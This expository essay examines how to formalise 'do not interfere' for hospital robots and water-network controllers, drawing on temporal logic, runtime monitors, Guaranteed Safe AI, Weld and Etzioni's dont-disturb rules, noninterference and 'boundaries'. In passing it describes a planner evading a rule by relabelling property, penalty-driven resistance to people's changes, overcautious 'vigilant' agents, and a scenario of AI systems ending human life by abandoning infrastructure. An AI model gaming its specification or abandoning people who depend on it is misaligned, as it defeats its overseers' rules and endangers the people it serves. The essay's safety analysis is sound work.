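# Specifying "do not interfere with" for robots and infrastructure controllers

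## What a checkable rule against interference consists of

Robots and automatic control systems affect people and things unrelated to their tasks. A delivery robot shares hospital corridors with patients, and the software that runs a water network determines, minute by minute, whether a street has pressure. The people who install these machines want them to do their job and otherwise leave the world alone, which in plain English is an instruction like "do not interfere with people or their property". Before anyone can test a machine against that instruction, someone has to restate it precisely enough for a mathematical proof, a program or an auditor to establish whether the machine obeyed. Most of the tools for this come from control engineering and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that writes requirements in mathematical notation and checks systems against them. Some come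 from research on AI safety.

A hospital delivery robot on its way from the pharmacy to a ward might come across a visitor reading a sign in a corridor, next to a parcel someone has left on the floor. The robot can squeeze past the visitor, push the parcel aside, or stop and wait. Such robots are now common. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots at a hospital in Qingdao, China, that travel at 2.0 metres per second, carry up to 300 kilograms per shelf, and use lifts and doors on their own.

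A second example is an invented but ordinary water district. Pumps fill an elevated tank, and valves divide the pipes into zones. Software controls the pumps and valves, using sensors that report the tank level and the pressure in each zone. Households, a dialysis clinic and the fire hydrants all draw on the same pipes. A robot that stops abruptly usually leaves things much as they were. But if the water software switches everything off, the tank drains and the taps run dry, so the software interferes by doing nothing.

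### What "interfere" can mean

The narrowest reading of "do not interfere with", the contact reading, forbids the machine to touch or hurt anyone. The wider change reading forbids it to alter what belongs to others, so a robot may not push someone else's parcel, even gently. The options reading forbids it to reduce what other people can do.

That last idea has a long history in political philosophy. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) counts a person as unfree to the degree that other people prevent him from doing what he "could otherwise do". Berlin was writing about human beings and ties coercion to deliberate interference, so only his measure of unfreedom applies to a robot, not the blame. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes something similar in machine learning, that a learning system should take account of its effect on the wellbeing and agency of others.

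The same event can pass under one reading and fail under another. In an account on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's site, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair describes crossing Forbes Avenue towards a delivery robot. The robot sat motionless on the curb cut, the ramp where the pavement drops to road level. The traffic light turned green while the student was still in the street, and the student barely managed to squeeze past the robot onto the pavement. The robot hit nobody and altered nobody's belongings, so it passes under the contact and change readings. It fails badly under the options reading because it blocked most of the student's way out of the traffic. The university evidently thought something had gone wrong. According to the Axios article *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, it paused testing and resumed only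 after the manufacturer, Starship, had changed the software.

The widest reading, a total ban on reducing other people's options, would ban the robot itself, because any robot in a corridor takes up floor where somebody else could have stood. Berlin saw the same difficulty among people and thought that where to draw the frontier was a matter for "haggling". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a different problem with the change reading. A machine penalized for any change to its environment has an incentive to resist changes that other people make. A robot told to keep the parcel where it is does best by stopping the owner from picking it up, and water software told to hold every pressure steady works against the fire crew that opens a hydrant.

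### From a sentence to a formula

The *controller* is the software that turns sensor values into commands to actuators such as motors, valves and switches. A *state* is the value, at one moment, of everything the rule might mention. In the corridor, the state consists of the positions of the robot, visitor and parcel, and the robot's speed. In the water district, it consists of the tank level, pressures, pump speeds and valve positions. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states over time.

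A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "a person is within one metre". Many predicates come from measurements. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines these using a function μ that assigns a number to each state x. The predicate is true whenever μ(x) ≥ 0. For "a person is within one metre", μ = 1 − d, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person.

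A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviours of the machine and its surroundings are allowed. To write one, engineers join predicates with words about time. In linear temporal logic, the most common notation, G means "always" and F means "eventually". Let *near* stand for "a person is within one metre" and *slow* for "the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second or less". Then

G (near → slow)

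requires that in every state where a person is near, the robot is slow. The table applies the formula to two seconds of an invented trace.

| Time (s) | Distance to visitor (m) | Speed (m/s) | near | slow | near → slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | no | no | holds |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | no | no | holds |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | no | no | holds |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | no | fails |
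| 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes | yes | holds |

The robot broke the rule at 1.5 seconds, and braking half a second later does not undo that.

A precisely written rule can still differ from the one its writer intended. Tumova and colleagues give a sample specification for an office robot that should, among other duties, keep off an epoxy floor. They write this requirement as ¬G epoxy, which by their own definitions means "not always on the epoxy". A robot that spends all day on the floor and leaves it once satisfies the formula. The intended rule is G ¬epoxy, "always not on the epoxy". If specialists can swap two symbols in a teaching example, a hospital's contractor can too, and a checker will then enforce the wrong rule.

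The *world model* describes how the surroundings respond to the machine's actions. It contains information that is in neither the formula nor the trace, such as how far the visitor might step in the next half second or how fast the tank empties at breakfast time.

### Rules that a trace can refute

The rule about slowing down has a convenient feature: when the robot breaks it, a finite stretch of trace proves as much. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this feature into a definition. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and call any set of such sequences a "property" (the word has nothing to do with ownership here). A property P is a *safety property* if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that nothing can repair:

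if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Informally, some bad thing never happens, and if it does happen there is an identifiable point at which it did. "The robot never touches a person" is a safety property, and so is "the pressure at the clinic never falls below the minimum".

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. "The medicine eventually reaches the ward" is an example. However late the robot is, it might still arrive, so no finite trace can show a violation. Wired's *As Robots Fill the Workplace, They Must Learn to Get Along* reports that delivery robots at Changi General Hospital in Singapore used to meet in hallways and freeze, each waiting for the other to move. This happened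 several times a day, and staff had to go and separate them. Such a standoff doesn't violate a rule against contact, and however long it lasts, it can't be shown to violate a rule that says only "eventually".

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any rule about traces therefore splits into a part whose violation can be observed and a part whose violation cannot, though either part may be trivial. Engineers often avoid the second part by setting a deadline. "The medicine arrives within twenty minutes" is a safety property because an observer can tell after twenty minutes whether the robot has broken it. A deadline can conflict with other rules, however. On a crowded afternoon, the robot may be unable to both arrive on time and keep its distance from everyone.

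The options reading fits this scheme poorly because it concerns what the visitor could have done if the robot had stood elsewhere, and a trace records only what he did. One remedy is a branching-time logic, which ranges over a tree of possible executions instead of a single one; Tumova and colleagues list several. A simpler remedy is a stand-in predicate, such as "at least 1.2 metres of clear width remain beside the robot" or "the robot is not standing on a curb cut". Anyone can check such a predicate against a trace, but it protects only the options its author thought of.

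### Before, during and after

A proof before deployment requires three inputs: the specification, a description of the controller, and a world model. The standard automatic method is model checking, in which a program determines whether the formula holds on every execution that the combined model allows. For a safety property, the proof uses what Alpern and Schneider call an invariance argument. In outline, this means finding a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. Control engineers apply the same idea with safe sets, from which the controller can always keep the system within the allowed states. A liveness property needs a different argument, typically based on a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of doors between the robot and the ward. Both kinds of proof cover situations that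 have never occurred, but only if the model includes them.

Monitoring during operation needs much less. A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace as it grows, and it needs only the specification and the states so far. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out that this works even without a model of the system. The monitor gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or undecided. For G (near → slow), the verdict stays undecided as long as the robot complies, because it could still break the rule later. With a model, the monitor can sometimes reach a verdict that it otherwise could not. In Bollig's example, either a harmless event or an error occurs, once, and never both, so after the harmless event the monitor can report "satisfied". The monitor reports "violated" only when the violation happens, which is too late if the violation is a collision.

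An audit after the event checks a stored trace against the specification. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains that a monitor can observe an execution either online or offline, so the audit may well use the same program as the live monitor. The auditor's one advantage over the live monitor is that the run has ended. Alpern and Schneider turn a finished execution into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever, so if the robot has shut down with the medicine still on board, "eventually delivered" is false and the auditor can report the violation.

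An audit is limited by what the machine recorded. The Qingdao robots keep delivery data and video of their movements and of each retrieval, which is good evidence of whether a box arrived and who opened it. To check a rule about distance, an auditor needs distances recorded at short intervals. A robot moving at 2.0 metres per second crosses a circle of one metre's radius around a person in at most a second, so a log with one entry per second can miss the entire encounter.

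### World model, specification, verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) arrange these pieces into a scheme with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They use "safety" broadly to mean correct behaviour in the respects that matter most, so their specifications may also contain liveness properties.

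A verifier needs the world model to check rules about outcomes. Without one, it can only check rules that relate the controller's inputs to its outputs, such as "Never command this valve to close by more than half." "The clinic never loses pressure" is a rule about an outcome, which depends on the pipes, the tank and the water use of several thousand people as well as on the controller's commands. Because people are hard to predict, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a single prediction, and the verifier must then confirm that the rule holds for all of them. For the visitor in the corridor, the set might contain every path he could take at up to a brisk walking pace.

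Some doubt about the model always remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to account for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the rule holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, with an ε of one in 100,000, the bound over an hour (36,000 steps) is about 0.70. Even a model that rarely errs can leave a fairly weak guarantee over an hour, which is one reason researchers disagree about how far such guarantees reach.

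The verifier's evidence also varies in strength. The strongest kind is a formal proof, ideally one short enough for a person to read. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer is weaker still. Specifications have their own scale, from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The rule about slowing down near people belongs at level 3, with hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally.

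Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification lists cleaning rooms, organising and fetching items, and "navigating safely around people, ensuring no harm comes to humans". No verifier could take that last phrase as input, because it contains no predicate, distance or time limit. It also leaves out people's belongings, so it would not protect the parcel in the hospital corridor.

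## Naming the people, things and facts that are protected

A rule against interference needs a list of what it protects, and a household robot's duty to see that "no harm comes to humans" does not provide one. In *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure humans or let them come to harm, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed a way to write the list without first defining harm. The user states facts about the world as logical sentences, and the machine may not make any of them false. Many of their examples concern software agents, such as one that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

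### Facts that a machine may not make false

In this setting, a planner reaches a goal by putting together a sequence of actions A₁, …, Aₙ. W₀ is a description of the world when the order arrives, and Wⱼ is a description of it after action Aⱼ. The plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of putting particular things in place of the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

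The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the sentence on the right. A hospital could protect the parcel in the corridor, along with everything else people leave lying about, by writing

dont-disturb(at(x, p) ∨ released(x)),

where ∨ means "or" and released(x) means that the owner of x has agreed that others may move it. As a plain statement about the world this would be false, since no object is at every place p. But the definition works instance by instance. If the parcel is at place 4 when the order arrives, it has to stay there unless its owner releases it. It was not at place 5, so the rule protects nothing about place 5.

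An "always" rule, G C, is already broken if C is false at the start. A dont-disturb rule amounts to C → G C, evaluated at the start for each instance, so the machine only has to avoid adding violations. If someone knocked over a warning sign before the robot arrived, the robot can leave it on the floor.

Some facts only need to be true again when the machine has finished. For these, Weld and Etzioni define *restore(C)*:

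if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or goal ⊨ ¬Cθ.

If the robot finds a fire door closed, it may open the door to pass through but must leave it closed afterward, unless its order was to open the door.

### Four ways to repair a plan

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect listed for that action with each protected sentence. The comparison returns "true" if the effect is bound to break the sentence and "false" if it cannot. Otherwise it returns the condition under which the effect would break the sentence. Suppose the planner considers pushing the parcel to clear the way to the ward. The listed effect is ¬at(parcel, 4), and the comparison returns ¬released(parcel), which means the push would break the sentence unless the owner has released the parcel. The planner then tries four repairs.

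The planner can *disavow* an effect that was already true at the start. If the parcel had a torn corner before the robot set off, a push that leaves it with a torn corner doesn't break a rule about intact parcels. The planner can *confront* an effect that occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false before the robot acts. If driving past would shift the parcel only when the robot's side tray is out, the planner adds a step that folds the tray in. The planner can *evade* by making the returned condition false. Here, the robot asks the visitor to release the parcel and pushes it only after he agrees. The disk-space agent evades by copying a file to tape before deleting it. If none of this works, the planner has to *refuse* the action and look for another, such as taking a different corridor. If it finds none, the robot declines the order.

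Whether evasion is acceptable depends on the exception in the rule. If the hospital had written "or the hospital owns x", a planner with access to the property register could list the parcel as hospital property and then push it, and the plan would still be formally safe.

Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the protected sentence. The whole search can still take much longer, because refusing actions may force the planner to look deeper for a plan, and it may never find one.

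### Which rule wins

Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent, because a machine that does nothing breaks none of them. This is an advantage over ordinary rules about what must be true, for which no general algorithm can decide whether a set is consistent. Weld and Etzioni illustrate this consistency with dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and". They read it as an order to leave the truth value of P alone for every x. Under their own definition, however, the rule forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start and so no action can make it false. Two separate rules, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), do have the intended effect.

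Rules that are consistent with each other can still conflict with the task. Weld and Etzioni therefore rank dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. An agent should refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files, but it should carry out an order that unavoidably leaves one file uncompressed. The planner looks for a safe plan first, then adds clean-up steps and drops any that it cannot achieve. But it may settle early on an action whose mess cannot be undone, when another action would have made no mess.

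Under a restore rule, the hospital robot may push the parcel aside and put it back afterwards, while a dont-disturb rule requires it to wait or find another way. A hospital might reasonably choose restore for parcels when the robot carries urgent medicine, but that choice would be hard to justify for a visitor's feet.

Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves. They sketch a way to add vigilance by giving each rule an extra argument naming whose actions it covers. With "self" the agent watches its own actions, with "Sam" it also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from breaking the rule, and with "everyone" it does the same for everyone in the building. They have serious doubts about the idea. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while someone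 is still working. They expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

Thirty years later, *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system for directing many robots with large AI models, left the inaction clause out of its "robot constitution" to avoid biasing the robots towards inaction. It also ranked a robot's duty to protect itself above its duty to obey, because people were more likely to order something that endangered the robot than the reverse. The constitution forbids tasks involving humans, animals or other living things, tasks involving sharp or electrical objects, and lifting anything heavier than a book. A program can check these categories fairly easily, but none of them covers ownership, so a robot could follow every rule and still take a stranger's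 parcel if it was light enough.

### The assumptions in a corridor

Weld and Etzioni present the scheme as an illustration. They assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that it alone causes change, and that its action descriptions list every effect. All three assumptions fail in a corridor. Weld and Etzioni end by asking how to weaken the first two.

The definition protects only what W₀ guarantees. If a parcel lies round a corner where the robot has not seen it, W₀ does not include it, and the robot can crush it without breaking the rule. A more cautious definition would protect anything the robot cannot rule out, but the robot would then have to treat every blind corner as occupied.

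Other people also change things. If the visitor picks up his parcel while the robot passes, at(parcel, 4) becomes false and the robot's plan fails the check, although the robot did nothing to the parcel. Under Restore, which compares the final state with W₀, the robot would have to take the parcel from its owner and put it back on the floor.

The requirement to list every effect is the hardest to meet. If the description of a push gives the parcel's new position but omits that the parcel now blocks a fire door, the planner finds no conflict with a rule that keeps fire doors clear. In the water district, turning one valve changes the pressure at hundreds of taps, and someone would have to list them all. Researchers have also tried to penalize changes that nobody listed, but that approach has its own difficulties.

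### Comparing the world with and without the machine

A definition from computer security does not need the list of effects. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for users who share a computer but must not influence each other. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, one group of users does not interfere with another if, after any sequence of commands, the second group observes exactly what it would have observed without the first group's commands.

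Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates this in a form suited to proofs. Let α be a sequence of actions and dom(a) the party that performs action a. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a party that must not interfere with v. Let test(α, a) be the result that the performer of a observes when a follows α. The system is secure if, for every α and every a,

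test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

In the curb cut example, let α consist of one action, the robot parking on the ramp, and let a be the wheelchair user's attempt to roll up it. After α, the attempt ends in the street. Once the purge deletes the parking from α, the same attempt ends on the pavement. The results differ, so the robot interferes.

This definition partly captures the options reading of interference, because it covers every action the other party might take, including those they never take. Like that reading, it cannot be checked from a single trace, because it compares two runs and only one of them happens.

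Rushby's version of the "unwinding theorem" reduces the task to three conditions on single steps, so a proof does not have to compare every pair of runs. First, if two states look the same to a party v, the same action must give v the same result in both. Second, that action must lead to states that again look the same to v. Third, an action by a party that must not interfere with v must leave the state looking the same to v as before. If these conditions hold, induction on the length of the run shows that actions by such parties, however many, make no difference to v.

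A robot in a corridor fails the last condition if it moves even a centimetre, because the movement changes what the visitor sees, and the motor hum and moving air reach him too. Purdue University notes that noninterference may be too restrictive and hard to apply to real computer systems. Machines that share pipes or wires with people cannot satisfy it. *Nondeducibility-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gamage and McMillin, 2009) describes a gas pipeline that serves several distributors. When one distributor adjusts its valve, the flow changes throughout the network, and a rival who knows the layout may be able to work out what happened.

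Computer security has weaker definitions, but they were made to protect secrets. Under *nondeducibility*, the least restrictive of the three that Gamage and McMillin compare, an action is acceptable as long as an observer cannot work out which action it was. In one of their circuits, two variable resistors sit in parallel and an observer measures only the total current. When the current falls, the observer cannot tell which resistance rose, so the secret is kept even though the current has changed. By the same standard, a water controller could cut off the dialysis clinic as long as the clinic could not tell which valve had closed.

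Rushby's treatment of permitted channels is more useful for physical machines. His main example is a device that encrypts messages. Information may pass from its plaintext side to its network side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. An action on the plaintext side may affect the network side only if one of these two components acts in between.

Consent has a similar structure. The robot may influence the visitor by asking a question, and the visitor may decide what happens to his parcel, but the robot may not affect the parcel unless the visitor acts in between. Rushby adds that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem. For example, if a nurse's tablet approves every request automatically, the robot has used the right channel even though nobody has consented.

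The Mobius consortium, a group of software security researchers, sorts permitted releases of secret information by what is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. A usable record of consent needs much the same details. For example, "The owner of parcel 17 agreed at 14:05 that the robot may move it within this corridor until 14:30" can serve as a predicate, while "The visitor agreed" is too vague to check.

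### A person as a region with a boundary

Speaking to someone and drugging him both alter the state of his brain, but most people would object only to the drug. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to express this difference mathematically through the route an influence takes. He divides the world at each moment t into the inside of a living system, Vₜ, its environment, Eₜ, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, Pₜ, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part, Aₜ, which the inside mainly controls. For the visitor in the corridor, the passive part includes his eyes, ears and skin, and the active part includes his voice and hand movements.

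When the robot beeps, the sound moves the visitor's eardrums, and his eardrums affect his brain. Someone who knew the complete current state of his body and senses could predict the next state of his brain without knowing where the robot is. A boundary is a *Markov blanket* if, once its state is known, the environment adds no information about what happens inside next. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation of a person's boundary as influence that bypasses the blanket, which Critch calls *infiltration*.

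Critch measures infiltration in bits:

infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is how much information Y gives about X to someone who already knows Z, and Agg combines the values over time, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. The corresponding leak outwards, *exfiltration*, would include reading someone's mind. No real boundary is perfect. Lakin gives the example of airborne viruses, which nobody can keep out. Critch therefore asks only for an approximate Markov blanket.

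However, bits are a poor measure of harm. Suppose a device is switched on at random half the time. While on, it sends out a pulse that the skin and senses do not register and that has a one in ten chance of stopping a person's heart. The infiltration in that step is about 0.05 bits. If the pulse instead flipped one unimportant molecule every time, the infiltration would be a full bit. A limit of 0.1 bits would therefore permit the deadly device and forbid the harmless one.

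The measure also depends on which histories its user considers possible. If the user considers only one history, in which a visitor stands alone in an empty corridor, almost any line around him appears to separate an inside from an outside.

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to use boundaries in specifications for advanced AI systems. In a discussion of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he gives a different test for when an action "pierces" a boundary. The test compares the predictions of two causal models of a person. In the simplified model, influence enters only through perception and leaves only through action. The other is the best model that has the same variables but also allows influence to cross the boundary directly. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simplified model's predictions worse, relative to the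 other model's, than they would have been without the action. A sound loud enough to damage the ear pierces the boundary, but ordinary speech does not, because the simplified model already includes hearing.

The table gives Dalrymple's answers to some harder cases.

| What someone does | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys all of a person's food sources without touching the person | Almost surely not | Food needs a separate, positive requirement |
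| Withholds a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Encloses a house in concrete with the person inside | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
| Shows a person an advertisement | Maybe | Familiar kinds of persuasion fit the model; unprecedented ones do not |

The answer about the concrete suggests that a robot on a curb cut also interferes, since it takes away some of the movement that the model predicts. As with dont-disturb, the verdict depends on the situation beforehand. Dalrymple adds that more concrete around someone who is already effectively a prisoner would cause no additional error. He calls advertising a weak point of the concept and wants further criteria against psychological harm.

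Finding the boundary of a moving body is also a technical problem. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, objected that when a grasshopper jumps, the parts of space that make up its Markov blanket change, so a fixed set of variables cannot represent it. John Wentworth replied that Markov blankets depend on statistical independence and need not be tied to fixed places, and Demski later withdrew the criticism. But Wentworth also admitted that he had no complete treatment of things that move, which matters for robots because they work among people who walk around.

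### Consent, breath and property

A definition that forbids all influence across a person's boundary also forbids surgery, even when the patient has asked for it, because the surgeon's knife crosses the skin. Dalrymple gives this example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) and warns of an overzealous protector that would stop the knife. He hopes that Critch can develop "boundary protocols", which would let people open their boundaries by agreement, but he does not yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

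Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Critch counts this as a crossing but not a violation, because Bailey opened up by following Bailey's own decision rule, the process by which a living system chooses its actions. Surgery can be treated the same way. The patient decides nothing under anaesthetic, so the decision that counts is the earlier one to sign the consent form. A specification can include that decision if the trace records it.

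A participant in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised the harder case of viruses that don't break through a cell's membrane because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. If opening the boundary is enough for consent, these viruses have consent. Similarly, a patient may sign a form after being lied to. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a discussion with a critic, Lakin concedes that consent does not always cancel a violation. A specification therefore has to define which agreements count, for instance only those from an adult who received certain information and can still withdraw. A robot may also be unable to recognise such an agreement through its sensors.

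The definition also needs a quantity. Another participant, replying to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, asked which toxins, and how much of them, one may feed someone before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's own breath is acceptable. People in a room inhale each other's breath, so a strict ban on crossing boundaries would forbid breathing near others. Dalrymple's test allows for normal "operating conditions", so ordinary stale air would probably pass, but someone still has to define the limits of normal. For a machine that releases disinfectant into a ward, the checkable rule is a concentration limit, which can come from toxicologists and regulators but not from a causal diagram.

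Property depends even more on convention. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch counts a fence around a family's yard and a national border as boundaries, along with skin, cell membranes and firewalls. Critch also warns that the word does not cover every arbitrary constraint or social norm. The parcel in the corridor has the same cardboard surface separating its contents from the air whether it belongs to the visitor, belongs to the hospital or is waiting for rubbish collection. However, its ownership changes what the robot may do with it.

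The participant who asked about breath saw this as a reason to adopt existing lines. Culture, local law and custom set property lines that vary widely from place to place, and a developer can build a system to match the ones in force. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) develops a version of this for robots that handle movable objects. It defines a plan as law-compliant if none of its actions violates the conclusions that follow from a given legal text. Reaching the goal is a separate property, so the planner can also reason about plans that reach it unlawfully or comply with the law without reaching it. This keeps the step-by-step form of dont-disturb but uses the law to determine what belongs to whom. The robot then depends on a correct reading of the law and on facts it may be unable to observe, such as who left the parcel there.

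### Whether a list of prohibitions is enough

The critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of prohibitions can keep humanity safe. Crossing a boundary can be right, as in surgery. More troublingly, AI systems could kill everyone without crossing anyone's boundary. They could run the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stop maintaining the machinery that keeps everyone alive.

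Lakin replied that if the systems had promised to support people, stopping would break that promise, which is a kind of theft and therefore a violation. This may be right as ethics, but a verifier can use it only if the specification includes the promise. It also stretches the concept a long way. One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* expected any precise definition to fail in one of two ways. A narrow boundary leaves easy ways to torture or destroy a person without crossing it. A boundary wide enough to include everything that matters to someone overlaps with everyone else's, so people cross it constantly, and a theory of implied consent would have to determine which crossings are acceptable. Another participant pointed out that nobody had proved this for all possible definitions. The burden of proof still seems to lie with the proposal's supporters, who have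 yet to produce a definition that avoids both problems.

Dalrymple's claim is narrower than the one the critic attacks. His "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis", quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, is that there is a set of human-understandable features of a possible future such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes existential safety highly probable. Existential safety here means roughly that AI does not wipe humanity out, which is far less than a good future. The compilation also quotes two other authors, who explain that a system built to this plan would probably not protect people from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, but would protect them from violence and pandemics. When asked in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agreed that boundaries will not be sufficient for safety and that things like clean water and clean air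 need their own specifications.

Dalrymple never claimed that prohibitions produce good outcomes, which answers the complaint that they don't. The case of the abandoned machinery still counts against relying on boundaries alone, because people die in that case. The remedy is for the specification to also cover the services people depend on, a list that grows whenever people come to depend on something new.

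In the water district, the addition changes the kind of rule engineers have to write. "The controller may not lower the pressure at the clinic" fits dont-disturb, and a controller that leaves every valve alone satisfies it. "The clinic has enough pressure" is an always rule, G(pressure at the clinic ≥ minimum). A burst main or high morning demand can break this rule without any action by the controller, so doing nothing no longer guarantees compliance. The rules are also no longer guaranteed to be consistent. When the tank is nearly empty, there may be no valve setting that supplies both the clinic and the fire hydrants, so someone has to decide in advance which comes first.

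## Limits on distance, speed and force, and who is at fault

A rule that lists protected people also needs limits on how close a machine may come to them, how fast it may move near them, and how hard it may touch them. Factories have the most practice in setting such limits. Their main rulebook for robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together but gave no details. ISO supplied details in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016, then moved most of them into the new edition of the main standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025).

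Two of the four methods replace "do not hurt anyone" with numerical limits. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps a moving robot far enough from people that it can stop before it reaches them. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but caps its force and pressure. Under the new edition, engineers validate the whole application rather than the robot alone, so an arm that hands over boxes of tissues needs a separate assessment before it carries hot metal bolts.

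### Keeping a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the distance between a person and the robot must never fall below a protective separation distance S. The formula from ISO/TS 15066, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives it, adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot stands still:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ.

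Suppose the hospital robot travels at vᵣ = 1 metre per second, takes Tᵣ = 0.1 seconds to react and needs another Tₛ = 0.3 seconds to stop. The visitor walks towards it at vₕ = 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that a related standard, ISO 13855, prescribes for such calculations.

| Term | What it allows for | Formula | Example (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person keeps walking until the robot stands still | vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | 0.64 |
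| Sᵣ | The robot keeps going until it reacts | vᵣTᵣ | 0.10 |
| Sₛ | The robot brakes, here at an even rate | ½vᵣTₛ | 0.15 |
| C + Zₕ + Zᵣ | Reach that the sensor misses, and errors in both measured positions | depends on the sensors | 0.20 |
| S | Total | | 1.09 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking, which the robot does not control. The intrusion allowance C covers how far a hand can get past a sensor before the sensor registers it. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, ISO 13855 sets C at 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 therefore adds about 13 centimetres.

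Engineers can also solve the formula for speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the fastest permitted approach at a measured distance S. With a for the robot's braking rate and all the allowances gathered into C,

v_max = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ.

At 1.09 metres this allows 1 metre per second, as in the example. At half a metre it allows 0.23 metres per second, and at 0.36 metres the robot must be standing still. The sample rule G (near → slow), which limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second within one metre, is stricter than this until the person is about 0.55 metres away. Closer than that it is too lax, because it would let the robot touch someone at 0.3 metres per second.

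A monitor can check the inequality easily, but the result is only as reliable as the values used. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people move towards its robot arm at no more than 0.8 metres per second, given the size of the workspace. With the paper's other values and even braking, S comes to 0.35 metres. ISO 13855 prescribes 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand, which would raise S to 0.63 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* leaves out the stopping term because its framework is meant to slow the robot without stopping it. The same paper notes that the functional safety standards require validated worst-case reaction times, including the effects of hardware faults, so an average measured under favourable conditions is not enough.

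Some machines have no fixed stopping time. A humanoid robot has to keep its balance, so the time it takes to stop depends on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and describes the resulting distance as a bounded value, not a certified one. An auditor who receives a figure for S should ask for the measurements behind Tᵣ and Tₛ before looking at the robot's logs.

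### Touching someone

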